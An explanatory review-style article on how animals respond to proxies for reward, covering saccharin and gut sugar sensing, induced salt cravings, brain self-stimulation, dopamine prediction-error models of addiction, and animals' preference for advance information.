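Digestion takes hours, so an animal must decide whether to keep eating a food before its body has measured the energy in it. Taste gives an earlier indication. In nature, sweet foods like ripe fruit and milk usually contain sugar, so sweetness is a good proxy for energy. Saltiness is likewise a proxy for sodium, which every mammal needs. Rats like sweetness even when they are well fed, but they like very strong salt only when they are short of sodium.

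### Working for saccharin

Saccharin tastes sweet but passes through the body unchanged, so it provides no energy. In 1950, the psychologists Fred Sheffield and Thornton Roby used it to test Hull's need-reduction theory. Rats still learned when the reward was saccharin. Valenstein and Weber's *Potentiation of Insulin Coma by Saccharin* quotes Sheffield and Roby's description of their studies as "essentially sham-feeding experiments", because the rats consumed something that did not nourish them.

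The attraction of sweetness seems to be largely inborn. A defender of Hull could argue that rats learn to like sweetness because sweet milk once fed them, but very young rats prefer saccharin to a solution of lactose, the sugar in milk. Rats' preference for saccharin also did not decline when they had it every day for 165 days, even though it gave them no nutrition. Sham drinking, in contrast, gradually loses its power to quench thirst.

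A preference for sweetness can also work against an animal's need for energy. Valenstein found in 1967 that well-fed rats preferred a 3 per cent glucose solution to saccharin, but that during 30 days of food restriction they preferred the saccharin, which provides no energy. This reversal did not always occur.

Valenstein and Weber injected rats with enough insulin to kill about half of untreated animals and let them drink saccharin, water or glucose. Glucose protected the rats. Over nine tests, significantly more rats died with saccharin than with water. One explanation they considered is that saccharin makes the pancreas release insulin, which would lower blood sugar further. If so, the rats' bodies were preparing for sugar that saccharin didn't supply. But they could only speculate about the mechanism, and saccharin might instead have slowed the breakdown of the injected insulin.

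### A sugar sensor in the gut

Sugar can be rewarding even to animals that cannot taste its sweetness. In *Food reward in the absence of taste receptor signaling*, de Araujo, Oliveira-Maia and colleagues (2008) studied mice that lacked a protein necessary for tasting sweetness. After six days of alternating access to water and sucrose, the mice drank significantly more of the sucrose, according to Scientific American's *Sensing Sweets Without Taste*. Drinking it released dopamine in the ventral striatum, the region that includes the nucleus accumbens. Scientific American also reports that the same mice never came to prefer sucralose, a calorie-free sweetener.

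Tan, Sisti and colleagues (2020), in *The Gut-Brain Axis Mediates Sugar Preference*, traced a pathway that could explain this. They let mice choose between glucose and acesulfame K, another calorie-free sweetener, at concentrations the mice found about equally attractive. The mice drank both at similar rates at first, but by 48 hours they drank almost only glucose. Mice that could not taste sweetness made the same switch.

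The pathway starts in the intestine, where glucose activates neurons of the vagus nerve. These excite neurons in the caudal nucleus of the solitary tract, a part of the brainstem that receives signals from the internal organs. Tan and colleagues identified about 200 vagal neurons that responded to glucose, and fewer than 1 per cent of these responded to the sweetener. When they used a toxin to silence the brainstem neurons that sugar activates, the mice still chose either sugar or sweetener over water, but no longer came to prefer sugar to sweetener.

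In another experiment, Tan and colleagues gave eight mice an engineered receptor that allowed a drug to activate the brainstem neurons. They then added the drug to whichever of two sugar-free flavoured drinks each mouse liked less. That drink rose from 18 to 61 per cent of the mice's consumption, although it was still the less sweet of the two. This is direct triggering, since the drug produced the signal for sugar without any sugar in the gut.

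The gut's sensor is also an imperfect measure of energy. It seems to depend on SGLT1, a protein that carries glucose across the gut wall. SGLT1 also carries a modified form of glucose that the body can't use for energy, and mice came to prefer this substance to sweetener just as they did real glucose. But SGLT1 does not carry fructose, which does provide energy, and mice developed no such preference for fructose. The brain therefore checks one proxy, sweetness, against another, the presence of molecules shaped like glucose. The second proxy probably misleads animals very little in nature, where fructose usually comes with glucose in the same fruit.

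De Araujo and colleagues had concluded that their mice valued sucrose for its calories alone. The result with modified glucose shows that calories aren't necessary. Digestion splits sucrose into glucose and fructose, so those mice may have been responding to the glucose.

The signal's route to the brain is less certain than its existence. Buchanan, Rupprecht and colleagues (2022), in *The preference for sugar over sweetener depends on a gut sensor cell*, traced the preference to particular cells in the gut lining, which supports the general account. But the review *Learning of food preferences* cites several studies in which animals still learned to prefer flavours paired with glucose after surgeons had cut the vagus nerve below the diaphragm. There may be a second route that compensates when the vagus nerve is cut.

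### Why sweeteners stay attractive

Animals lose some interest in sweetener, as one might expect if the gut can distinguish it from sugar. Beeler, McCutcheon and colleagues (2012), in *Taste uncoupled from nutrition fails to sustain the reinforcing properties of food*, found that sweet taste without nutrition was a much less effective reward than sucrose. Over time, animals worked harder for sucrose but not for sweet taste alone, though they still preferred it and consumed more of it.

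The silencing experiment suggests why. The inborn attraction to sweetness and the learned preference for sugar depend on different circuits, so the attraction can persist at full strength without the preference. A sweetener doesn't produce the learned preference, but it also causes no penalty like the renewed thirst that follows drinking salt water.

People also seldom consume sweeteners in conditions that would reveal the difference. The mice in Tan's experiment had two distinguishable drinks side by side for two days. A person who has a diet drink with lunch absorbs nutrients from the food soon afterwards, and the brain might attribute them to the drink. Rats can make this kind of mistake. Sclafani (2016), in *Ingestive Classics*, describes a 1968 experiment by Garvin Holman in which rats drank flavoured saccharin just before liquid food entered their stomachs through a tube. They learned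 to prefer that flavour, although the drink contained no calories.

*Non-caloric sweetener effects on brain appetite regulation* (Chakravartti, Jann and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a sweetener makes people hungrier. On different days, 75 adults aged 18 to 35 had a drink containing 75 grams of sucrose, a drink with enough sucralose to taste equally sweet, and water. The researchers used magnetic resonance imaging to measure blood flow in the hypothalamus, a brain region that helps control appetite, and asked participants how hungry they were over the next two hours.

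Blood flow in the lateral hypothalamus was higher after sucralose than after either sucrose or water. Participants were also hungrier after sucralose than after sucrose, but no hungrier than after water. The University of Southern California's press release, Abrams (2025), *Calorie-free sweeteners can disrupt the brain's appetite signals*, says that the sweetener "increases appetite, especially in people with obesity". The hunger ratings don't support that, because they show only that sugar reduced hunger and sucralose didn't, as one would expect of a drink with no energy. The difference in blood flow between sucralose and water does suggest that sweetness affects the hypothalamus even when no sugar follows.

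A trial published in June 2026 did not find this difference. In *Brain and physiological responses to flavored waters with different sweeteners*, Smeets, Veit and colleagues gave 30 adults of healthy weight water and five sweet drinks, one with 25 grams of sucrose and the others with sucralose or other sugar substitutes. Blood flow in the hypothalamus did not differ between any of the drinks. One of the researchers worked for Tate & Lyle, the company that made the drinks, but the designs of the two trials can account for much of the disagreement. The 2025 trial used three times as much sugar in a smaller volume, and its sucralose drink was correspondingly sweeter. It also found a significant difference between sucralose and water only in participants with obesity, whom the 2026 trial did not include.

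Smeets and colleagues did find that blood flow in the ventral tegmental area, a source of dopamine, was about 8 per cent lower half an hour after a sucrose drink than after water or a drink containing sucralose or monk fruit extract. So the human brain responds differently to sugar than to some sweeteners, but neither trial tested whether people learn to prefer sugar as mice do. The review *Do Nonnutritive Sweeteners Alter Appetite and Food Preferences in Children?* similarly notes that children's food choices may not depend on the mechanisms found in rodents.

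### Ultra-processed food and excess

Artificial sweeteners make sweetness a false sign of energy. Cheap sugar does provide the energy its taste indicates, but in larger amounts than the body needs. Tan and colleagues cite estimates that the average American consumed less than 10 pounds of sugar a year in the 1800s and consumes more than 100 today. The gut's sugar sensor does not prevent this excess, and may encourage it by making sugar more attractive than sweetness alone would. *Gut–brain circuits for fat preference* describes a similar pathway for fat, so a food rich in both sugar and fat could produce both signals.

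In *Ultra-Processed Diets Cause Excess Calorie Intake and Weight Gain* (2019), Kevin Hall and colleagues tested how ultra-processed food affects how much people eat. Ultra-processed foods, such as packaged snacks and many ready meals, are industrial products made largely from refined ingredients and additives. Twenty adults lived in a research hospital for four weeks. They spent two weeks on an ultra-processed diet and two on a minimally processed one, in random order, and could eat as much as they liked. The researchers served meals that were matched across the two diets for total calories, sugar, fat, fibre and salt.

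The participants ate about 500 kilocalories a day more on the ultra-processed diet. They gained 0.9 kilograms in those two weeks and lost 0.9 kilograms in the two weeks on the other diet. Extra sweetness probably doesn't explain the difference, since the meals offered contained the same proportion of sugar. The participants also rated the two diets as about equally pleasant. But they ate the ultra-processed meals faster, and the solid food in those meals had nearly twice as much energy per gram. Perhaps they took in more energy before the slower signals of fullness arrived. If so, they overate because the signal to stop came late rather than because eating was more rewarding, much as a thirsty mouse would drink too much if only changes in its blood could end its thirst.

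Later trials support the main finding but leave its size uncertain. Hamano and colleagues (2024) gave nine overweight or obese Japanese men each type of diet for a week. The men ate about 800 kilocalories a day more on the ultra-processed diet, gained 1.1 kilograms more and chewed less for each calorie. In a longer trial in England, Dicken and colleagues (2025) gave 55 adults each diet at home for eight weeks. Both diets followed national guidelines for healthy eating. Participants lost about 2 per cent of their body weight on the minimally processed diet and 1 per cent on the ultra-processed one. Ultra-processed food therefore doesn't always cause weight gain. The effect depends on what the food contains and probably on what people ate before.

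### A craving before the first taste

Sweetness is attractive with or without hunger, but intense saltiness can change from repulsive to attractive. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, showed that this can happen quickly. They trained 12 rats in a chamber where a metal lever sometimes emerged from the wall with a sound. Each time, a tube then delivered a 9 per cent salt solution, about three times as salty as seawater, into the rat's mouth. The rats quickly learned to turn away from the lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall. A second lever was followed by sugar water, which the rats liked, and a third was followed by nothing.

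None of the rats had ever been short of sodium. After at least 50 pairings of lever and salt, Robinson and Berridge injected the rats with two drugs that imitate severe sodium deficiency. The next day, the salt lever appeared without the salt. The rats approached, sniffed and nibbled it on its first appearance that day, although they had only ever found the solution disgusting. Their interest in the other two levers did not increase, so the injections had not simply made them more excitable. When they later received the salt solution, they licked as rats do for pleasant tastes.

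After the rats had free access to salt for several days, their sodium levels returned to normal and the salt lever lost much of its attraction, although they hadn't tasted the 9 per cent solution again. Robinson and Berridge acknowledge that earlier training with the sugar lever may have made it easier for the rats to treat a lever as attractive, but that can't explain why only the salt lever's attraction changed.

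Every past experience with this lever had been bad. If the rats had relied on its learned value alone, they would have had to taste the salt in their new state, probably several times, before approaching the lever. Instead, they seem to have remembered that the lever meant saltiness, and their brains worked out afresh what saltiness was worth. Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, proposed a model that Robinson and Berridge apply to this case. In simplified form, the motivational value of a cue is

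V = r + log κ + γV′,

where r is the reward learned in the past, κ represents the current state of the body, and γV′ is the value of what comes later, discounted for delay. In the state in which the rat was trained, κ = 1, so log κ is zero and the learned value stands. When sodium runs low, κ rises, and if it rises enough, V becomes positive even though r is negative.

The equation describes the reversal but does not fully explain it. If κ were the same for every cue, the lever that signalled nothing should also have become attractive. So κ must depend on what a cue predicts as well as on what the body lacks. The brain must also already contain some connection between low sodium and the taste of salt. The rats could not have learned that connection, because they had never been short of sodium.

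### How the craving ends

In *Rapidly decreasing phasic dopamine responses precede a hedonic switch*, Bazzino, Russchen and colleagues (2026) studied the return to normal as it happened by infusing salt solution into rats' mouths while measuring dopamine in the nucleus accumbens. The infusions produced signs of appetite only in rats that were short of sodium. This appetite faded during the session when the solution was strong, but not when it was weak. In the rats that reached satiety, both appetite and dopamine fell sharply rather than gradually, with dopamine falling just before the behaviour changed. These drops came only after the rats had received enough sodium to replace the amount typically lost in such a deficiency.

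In the experiments in *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens had no effect on salt appetite. This suggests that the fall in dopamine may not have ended the appetite, despite the timing. The dopamine neurons' responses to salt did depend on the animal's sodium balance, so dopamine there may help to update the value of salt for later without being necessary for the appetite itself. Robinson and Berridge's rats started wanting salt without such an update, but to stop at the right point, a rat still needs some signal of how much it has taken in.

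### Inborn rules for learned cues

Rats did not evolve with metal levers, so no gene could specify a liking for them. Steven Byrnes's *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* explains how genes could still produce the behaviour. In his model, one part of the brain learns about the world and predicts what is about to happen to the body. Another part, in the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains inborn rules, such as that salt is good when sodium is low. When the lever appears, the learning part predicts salt whether or not the rat needs it. The inborn circuit responds differently to that prediction when sodium is low, making the rat want to approach the lever.

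On this reading, the genome can steer a learning brain towards a bodily goal without specifying any of the objects the animal will learn about. It needs only a rule that applies to a small set of predictions about the body. "Goal" is a loose word here, because the rat need not represent fitness, or even sodium balance. The rule concerns a taste, so a substance that tasted salty but contained no sodium would presumably be just as attractive at first.

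Other experiments show that this steering has limits. Byrnes describes work by Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine, who trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. They then made the rats thirsty instead of hungry and disconnected both devices. The rats pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain, even though only the lever had given them something to drink. Rats that had already tried the sugar water and the pellets while thirsty did favour the lever. The rats therefore had to learn from experience that sugar water is especially good when they are thirsty, whereas the salt-deficient rats needed no such experience.

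Robinson and Berridge attribute the difference to the type of learning. Their lever was a cue that predicted salt whatever the rat did, whereas Dickinson and Balleine's rats had to choose an action, possibly based on how good its past results had been. Byrnes doubts that this distinction matters much to the rat and suggests that delay is more important. The salt arrived the moment the lever withdrew, after about eight seconds, whereas a rat that wanted sugar water had to press a lever, walk to a dispenser and push open a flap. Byrnes proposes that predictions about the body fade over even a few seconds and a few intervening steps, so they never reach the inborn circuit. Learned values can spread back over much longer delays, but they reflect the state the animal was in when it learned them.

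One of Balleine's own results supports the delay explanation. Opening the flap is an action, like pressing the lever, yet rats' flap-opening changed as soon as their hunger did. The smell of food behind the flap might explain this, but Byrnes cites a more systematic 1995 study, which also found that relearning mattered more for distant consequences than for immediate ones. Both explanations could be partly right. Varying the delay between a salt cue and the salt, without requiring the rat to do anything, would help to distinguish between them.

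An animal can act on a past need at one step of a task and on its current need at the next. Rats that had learned to press a lever for food while hungry still pressed it often when full, but seldom opened a flap to collect the food.

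## Brain stimulation and addictive drugs

Sugar and salt act on the brain's reward system through the tongue and the gut. Electrodes and drugs can bypass both, so they are the clearest examples of triggering that system directly.

### Rats that stimulate their own brains

In the early 1950s, the psychologist James Olds discovered by accident that electrical stimulation of the brain can be rewarding. While watching a rat wander in the open, he sometimes pressed a button to send a quarter-second burst of current through an electrode in its brain. He noticed that the rat kept going back to where it had received the last burst, according to the National Academy of Sciences' biographical memoir *James Olds* (1999).

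In *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*, Olds and Milner (1954) let 15 rats stimulate their own brains by pressing a lever, and compared how much they pressed with the current on and off. The four rats with electrodes in the septal area, near the middle of the forebrain, spent 75 to 92 per cent of their time pressing while the current was on, and far less when it was off. Some of Olds's rats later pressed as often as 5,000 times an hour and continued for 24 hours without rest, according to Macmillan's *Lever pressing for electrical stimulation to the brain*. Whether rats sought stimulation depended on where the electrode was placed. In an early survey of 76 sites, rats sought stimulation at 36 and avoided it at 11.

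An experiment with one lever can show that a rat finds stimulation rewarding, but not how stimulation compares with something the rat needs. In 1965, Aryeh Routtenberg and Janet Lindy gave hungry rats two levers, one for food and one for stimulation, for an hour a day, which was their only chance to eat. Rats with septal electrodes pressed for enough food to live on. Some with electrodes in the hypothalamus pressed almost entirely for stimulation and lost so much weight that they were in danger of starving.

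The gut soon makes a mouse thirsty again after it drinks salt water, but the rats had no comparable signal to correct the electrical reward. Their hunger presumably grew as they starved, but it competed with a reward that was instant and did not satiate them.

### Dopamine as an error signal

Cocaine, amphetamines, opiates, nicotine, cannabinoids and alcohol all raise dopamine in the nucleus accumbens to some degree (Keiflin and Janak, 2015, *Dopamine Prediction Errors in Reward Learning and Addiction*). What an animal learns from this depends on what its dopamine neurons normally signal. In the 1990s, Wolfram Schultz and colleagues found that these neurons fire a burst when a monkey receives food it did not expect. Once the monkey has learned that a cue predicts the food, the burst comes at the cue, and the food causes little or no change. If the food then fails to arrive, the neurons briefly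 fire less than usual. The neurons therefore seem to signal a *reward prediction error*, the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected.

Computer scientists had already used such errors in an algorithm called temporal-difference learning. The learner assigns each situation a value V, its prediction of the reward to come. When it moves from one situation to the next and receives reward R, the error is

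δ = R + V(next) − V(previous).

The learner then adds a fraction of δ to the value of the previous situation. This version leaves out the discount for delayed rewards. Learning stops when the predictions are right, because δ is then zero.

### A surge that learning cannot cancel

The neuroscientist David Redish, in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry* (2004), built a model of what happens when a drug interferes with this process. Cocaine raises dopamine chemically, whether or not the animal expected the drug. Redish therefore changed the error, for a drug, to

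δ = max[R + V(next) − V(previous) + D, D],

where D is the size of the drug's dopamine surge. The error can never fall below D, so every dose increases the value of the situation that led to it.

Suppose one cue predicts food and another predicts a drug. The food and the drug each give an ordinary reward of R = 1, and the drug also produces a surge of D = 0.2. Nothing of value follows either reward, and each trial adds half the error to the cue's value.

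| Trial | Error with food | Value of food cue | Error with drug | Value of drug cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.20 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.30 | 1.05 |
| 4 | 0.13 | 0.94 | 0.20 | 1.15 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.999 | 0.20 | 1.75 |

The food cue's value settles at 1, while the drug cue's value rises by 0.1 with every dose from the fourth onwards and reaches 10.75 after a hundred doses. Redish's own simulations used a much smaller surge of 0.025, so that the drug begins as an ordinary reward and its excess value builds slowly.

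The unlimited growth depends on taking the maximum. If the surge were simply added to the reward, the error would reach zero once the cue's value was 1.2, and the drug would act like a slightly larger meal. Dopamine measurements in rats give some support to the stronger assumption. Keiflin and Janak report that cocaine keeps causing dopamine surges after rats have learned to expect it, whereas food does not. But they note that nobody had tested whether the animals learn anything from these surges.

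The model could explain why a drug becomes harder to give up the longer someone uses it. A large enough alternative reward could still draw the simulated agents away from the drug, but the more often they had taken it, the larger the alternative had to be. They were also less sensitive to the drug's cost than to the cost of natural rewards. Redish thought it "highly unlikely" that learned value really grows without limit, because the body adapts to drugs. When he made dopamine 1 per cent less effective after each dose, the agents behaved similarly but all values stayed finite.

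### Tests of blocking

Redish concluded from the model that cocaine and other addictive drugs should not show an effect called *blocking*. If a rat has learned that a tone predicts food, and a light then comes on together with the tone, the rat learns little about the light. The tone already predicts the food, so there is no error to learn from. But if cocaine always produces an error, a rat should learn about the light even when the tone already predicts cocaine.

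An artificial dopamine signal can prevent blocking. In a 2013 experiment that Keiflin and Janak describe, Steinberg and colleagues taught rats that a sound predicted sugar, then added a light. While the rats consumed the expected sugar, the researchers activated the rats' dopamine neurons with a laser. These rats later went to the sugar port when they saw the light alone, while rats that received the same activation between trials mostly did not.

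However, Panlilio and colleagues found blocking when they tested cocaine itself in rats. Jaffe, Pham and colleagues (2014), in *The Absence of Blocking in Nicotine High-Responders as a Possible Factor*, replied that cocaine may have been the wrong drug to test. Cocaine mainly keeps dopamine from being cleared away and can make dopamine neurons fire less, whereas nicotine increases the brief bursts that carry the error signal. But Keiflin and Janak cite a study in which cocaine increased burst firing in awake rats.

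Jaffe and colleagues tested nicotine and food in 134 rats. After training, the rats could press a lever to turn on the second cue. With food, rats made 69 per cent of their presses on this lever if the first cue had not predicted the reward, and 59 per cent if it had, a sign of blocking. With nicotine, the figures were 55 and 57 per cent. They concluded that nicotine resists blocking. But the 55 per cent figure was not significantly above the 50 per cent expected by chance, so there was little learning that could be blocked. The effect of earlier training also did not differ significantly between food and nicotine (p = 0.08).

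Another response was to change the model. *A neurocomputational model for cocaine addiction* (2009) adds a reward threshold that rises with long-term drug use, and this version does predict blocking with cocaine. Redish himself moved to a broader theory in *A unified framework for addiction* (2008), written with Jensen and Johnson. It attributes addiction to several different weaknesses in how brains make decisions, so evidence against one need not count against the others.

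Some evidence from heavy cocaine use also fits the original model poorly. Keiflin and Janak describe rats whose cocaine use had escalated over many days. The dopamine signals that accompanied their drug-seeking had become much weaker, although under the model they should have grown. In people with cocaine addiction, the brain encodes prediction errors more weakly than usual, according to Neuroscience News' *How Cocaine Rewires Brain's Reward System*. This was because their brains responded less to the reward received, not because their expectations differed.

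### Cocaine as a bodily need

Redish's model also leaves out the way rats pace themselves. A rat with free access to cocaine takes several doses in quick succession, then spaces the rest quite evenly. If the doses are larger, it takes fewer, so its total intake hardly changes. This looks more like an animal keeping something at a steady level than one pursuing an ever more valuable reward.

Keramati, Durand and colleagues (2017) developed this idea into a model in *Cocaine addiction as a homeostatic reinforcement learning disorder*. They assume that cocaine raises some internal variable, probably related to dopamine's effects on neurons in the nucleus accumbens. A dose is rewarding to the extent that it brings this variable closer to its set point. As the drug wears off, the variable falls and another dose becomes rewarding. But each dose also raises the set point slightly, and it falls only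 slowly when the animal goes without cocaine.

The moving set point explains why access time matters. Rats that can take cocaine for one hour a day keep their intake low and stable, while rats with six hours a day take more and more. In the model, the set point recovers in the 23 hours after a one-hour session, but not in the 18 hours after a six-hour session. With six-hour sessions, it therefore rises from day to day, and the rat needs more cocaine to reach it.

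Keramati and colleagues tested a prediction that set their model apart from earlier set-point models, in which a rat takes a dose as soon as its cocaine level falls to the set point. In their model, the level fluctuates around the set point, and the rat waits until it is some way below. If the dose suddenly shrinks, one dose no longer brings the level back up, so the rat should take several in quick succession. They gave 21 rats doses of 1 milligram for an hour, then 0.125 milligrams for another hour. The first two intervals between doses after the change were significantly shorter than later ones, as predicted. But animals often respond faster for a while when a reward shrinks or disappears, so the burst alone does not show that the rats were returning to a set point.

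A larger problem is that the model has to assume rats are below their set point before they have ever had cocaine, because otherwise the first dose would not be rewarding. Keramati and colleagues acknowledge that the only objective measure of this deficit is drug-taking. They suggest that bare laboratory cages cause the deficit by giving rats too little stimulation. In the "Rat Park" experiment, rats that lived together in a large, varied enclosure drank much less morphine than rats that lived alone in standard cages. This shows that surroundings affect drug use, but the difference could have explanations that don't involve a set point, such as the rats having more to do.

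Researchers can use Olds's method to measure changes in the reward system without relying on drug-taking. They find a rat's reward threshold, the weakest brain stimulation it will work for. In *Persistent Anhedonia After Intermittent Long-Access Nicotine Self-Administration in Rats*, published in 2025, rats could take nicotine in 23-hour sessions three times a week. For the first four weeks, their thresholds did not change when they stopped. In weeks five and seven, their thresholds rose significantly, so they needed stronger stimulation. This slow change resembles both the moving set point and the rising threshold in the 2009 revision of Redish's model, although the experiment used nicotine rather than cocaine and did not test either model.

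Another 2025 study, *Nicotine enhances the ability of cues to control behavior*, suggests an effect that neither model includes. Nicotine strengthened mice's dopamine responses to learned cues. It did not make them work harder for sugar itself, but some mice worked harder when cues associated with reward helped maintain their behaviour. A drug may therefore strengthen other signals of reward as well as producing its own.

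### When rats have a choice

Most of the evidence for both models comes from rats that had little to do besides take a drug. In 2007, Magalie Lenoir, Serge Ahmed and their colleagues let rats choose between intravenous cocaine and water sweetened with saccharin, and 94 per cent preferred the saccharin. Neither larger doses of cocaine nor a history of escalating use reversed this preference. Saccharin provides no energy, so the rats that preferred it were still choosing a false reward.

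Ahmed's laboratory also found a reason why lever-pressing can exaggerate the value of cocaine. Researchers often measure how much an animal wants something by counting how many times it will press a lever as each reward requires more presses. But cocaine is a stimulant, and the cocaine already in a rat's body may make it press more. In *Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats* (2010), the researchers tested 23 rats with a ten-minute delay after each reward, long enough for the stimulant effect to wear off. The rats then worked much less for cocaine, while their effort for sweet water did not change.

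In Redish's model, an agent can prefer a large enough alternative to the drug, but its preference should shift towards the drug with experience. In Ahmed's laboratory, fewer than 15 per cent of even the heaviest users preferred cocaine to saccharin. The model might describe this minority, but not most rats that take cocaine repeatedly. In the set-point model, cocaine also becomes more rewarding after heavy use, though not necessarily more rewarding than saccharin. Some of Routtenberg and Lindy's rats still preferred brain stimulation when food was the alternative. Stimulation may compete better than cocaine with other rewards because it acts immediately, whereas dopamine rises with a delay after an injection of cocaine.

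Cues associated with a drug can strongly drive behaviour even when an animal prefers another reward. In *Conditioned stimuli associated with cocaine*, rats chose grain over cocaine on about 70 to 80 per cent of trials. The experimenters then extinguished the rats' lever-pressing and brought back the sounds and lights that had accompanied each reward. The cocaine cues produced more pressing than the grain cues, and did so again three and eight weeks later. When other rats chose between sucrose and grain, the cue for the reward they preferred produced more pressing. Redish's model could explain the difference if cocaine's cues had acquired an excessive learned value, but it would also need to explain why that value did not make the rats prefer cocaine.

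Company can draw rats away from drugs even more strongly than food can. In 2018, Marco Venniro and his colleagues let rats choose between a drug and a short meeting with another rat. The rats consistently chose the meeting over methamphetamine or heroin, including those that scored highest on a test of addiction-like behaviour. They took more of the drug when the researchers delayed the meeting or punished them for choosing it.

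## Curiosity in animals and people

Dopamine neurons respond to the prospect of information as well as to water, food and drugs. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka (2009) discovered this by offering monkeys advance information about a drink, in *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal preference for advance information about upcoming rewards*.

### Early news about water

Two rhesus monkeys chose between two coloured targets by looking at one, and a few seconds later received a large or a small drink of water. Both sizes were equally likely whichever target they chose. After they chose one colour, a symbol appeared whose shape indicated the size of the coming drink, while after the other colour the symbol's shape was random. Within days, one monkey chose the informative colour about 80 per cent of the time and the other chose it nearly always.

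Advance knowledge might have helped the monkeys enjoy the water, perhaps by letting them prepare their mouths for a large drink. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka therefore ran a second version in which an informative symbol always appeared well before the water, so the monkeys' choice affected only whether they got the information immediately or after a delay. They still chose to get it immediately, and when the experimenters swapped the meanings of the colours, the monkeys switched their choices too.

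During the first task, the researchers recorded from 47 neurons that they identified as dopamine neurons from their electrical activity. These neurons fired more when the symbol for a large drink appeared and less when the symbol for a small one did, as neurons that signal prediction errors should. But they also fired more in response to the informative colour than to the other one. The informative colour was followed by a symbol that showed which drink was coming, and the other colour by a meaningless symbol, but large and small drinks were equally likely after either colour. Neurons that tracked only the expected amount of water would therefore have responded equally to both colours.

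So something must add value to the informative colour. It could be a bonus, I, for the information itself:

½B + ½S + I.

Or the symbol for a large drink might become more attractive than the drink justifies, by an amount g, while the symbol for a small drink becomes less attractive by a smaller amount, b:

½(B + g) + ½(S − b).

Either way, the monkey prefers the informative colour. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka acknowledge that their experiment does not show how the brain assigns the extra value, but they did find that the neurons' response to the colours was stronger in the monkey with the stronger preference. In the other monkey, the response was stronger in sessions when the monkey chose information more often.

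If one set of neurons signals the value of both water and information, an animal could trade one for the other. In later experiments, including one by Blanchard and colleagues in 2015, monkeys gave up some of their water to learn in advance how much they would get (cited in Ajuwon, Ojeda and colleagues, 2022, *Paradoxical choice and the reinforcing value of information*).

It is less clear that this is curiosity in the sense of an intrinsic drive. Yong (2009), in *Why information is its own reward*, points out that the monkeys were thirsty and the information was about water. Thirst may have made the information valuable, just as it makes water valuable. Repeating the experiment with monkeys that weren't thirsty would help to settle this. Ajuwon, Monteiro and colleagues (2024) review such experiments in *To know or not to know* and note that most offer information about the size or timing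 of food rewards, whereas a genuinely curious animal should also want to know about things it can't consume.

### Birds that give up food for a signal

The monkeys in the 2009 experiment lost nothing by choosing information, but pigeons will give up more than half their food for it. *Irrational choice and the value of information* (Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik, 2015) describes experiments by Thomas Zentall and his collaborators in which pigeons chose between two options. One gave food 20 per cent of the time, and a signal showed immediately whether food was coming. The other gave food 50 per cent of the time, but its signals were uninformative. The pigeons preferred the first option.

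Over 100 choices, a pigeon that always takes the informative option gets food about 20 times, while one that always takes the other option gets food about 50 times. The first pigeon therefore misses about 60 per cent of the food it could have had. A pigeon that chose at random would do better than the first, getting food about 35 times.

Vasconcelos and colleagues repeated the experiment with starlings, which had to wait ten seconds for each outcome. Six birds chose the informative option 99.9 per cent of the time. Their preference did not change when the experimenters lowered that option's chance of food from 20 to 15 and then to 10 per cent, although by then they were losing 80 per cent of the available food. At 5 per cent, the birds varied more and chose the informative option about 75 per cent of the time. Because they chose the better alternative more often, they would have received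 food about 16 times in 100 choices, compared with 10 times when the informative option's chance of food was 10 per cent. They reliably avoided the informative option only when it never gave food.

The birds had learned how likely food was after each colour. When the experimenters let them choose directly between the colours, they usually preferred the one that guaranteed food to the uninformative ones, and the uninformative ones to the one that ruled food out. They also wanted food, since the experimenters kept them at about 90 per cent of their normal weight. But they could eat freely for four hours every afternoon, so losing food in the morning did not endanger them. A bird that had to live on the food it got in the experiment might choose differently, as some of the rats did when brain stimulation competed with their only meal of the day.

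In another group of starlings, Vasconcelos and colleagues removed the signal for food, so that the informative option produced a colour only when no food was coming. These birds at first strongly preferred the option with more food, but after a few sessions they switched, and they ended up choosing the informative option about 98 per cent of the time. Experience weakens the false relief of sham drinking, but it drew the starlings to the worse option, because they had to learn that the absence of a colour meant food was coming before it could attract them.

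### Information or good news

One explanation for these preferences is that animals find it rewarding to reduce uncertainty, whatever they learn. The main alternative is *conditioned reinforcement*, in which a signal that regularly precedes food becomes rewarding by association, and the animal chooses the informative option to see that signal. A signal that no food is coming should repel the animal, so this theory works only if the food signal attracts it more strongly than the no-food signal repels it.

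Some versions of this theory emphasise contrast. When a pigeon chooses the 20 per cent option, good news raises the chance of food by 80 percentage points and bad news lowers it by 20. But bad news comes four times as often, so the rises and falls cancel on average. Contrast can therefore explain the preference only if one large rise counts for more than four small falls.

If animals seek information for its own sake, their preference for it should be strongest when the chance of food is 50 per cent. A signal then resolves one bit of uncertainty on average, compared with 0.72 bits when the chance is 20 per cent and 0.47 bits when it is 10 per cent. The starlings' preference was no weaker at a 10 per cent chance of food than at 20 per cent, but it was so close to 100 per cent that a modest weakening might not have shown. The review by Ajuwon and colleagues cites conflicting evidence from pigeons.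 The preference for information grew with uncertainty in one study but not in another.

A 2022 experiment by Ajuwon and colleagues tested whether rats seek information even when it is bad news. Twenty-four rats chose between two levers, each of which led to sugar pellets half the time after a ten-second wait. With one lever, sounds indicated whether food was coming. Eight rats heard one sound before food and another before no food, eight heard a sound only when food was coming, and eight heard a sound only when it wasn't. If the rats wanted to know the outcome, all three groups should have preferred the informative lever. If they wanted to hear a sound associated with food, the last group should not have preferred it, because the only sound they could hear meant no food.

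All three groups came to prefer the informative lever. In the last three sessions, they chose it 99.8 per cent of the time when both outcomes had a sound, 98.8 per cent when only food did, and 90 per cent when only the absence of food did. This seems to favour the explanation based on information, but the last group developed the preference more slowly, which suggests that an explicit signal for food also has its own effect.

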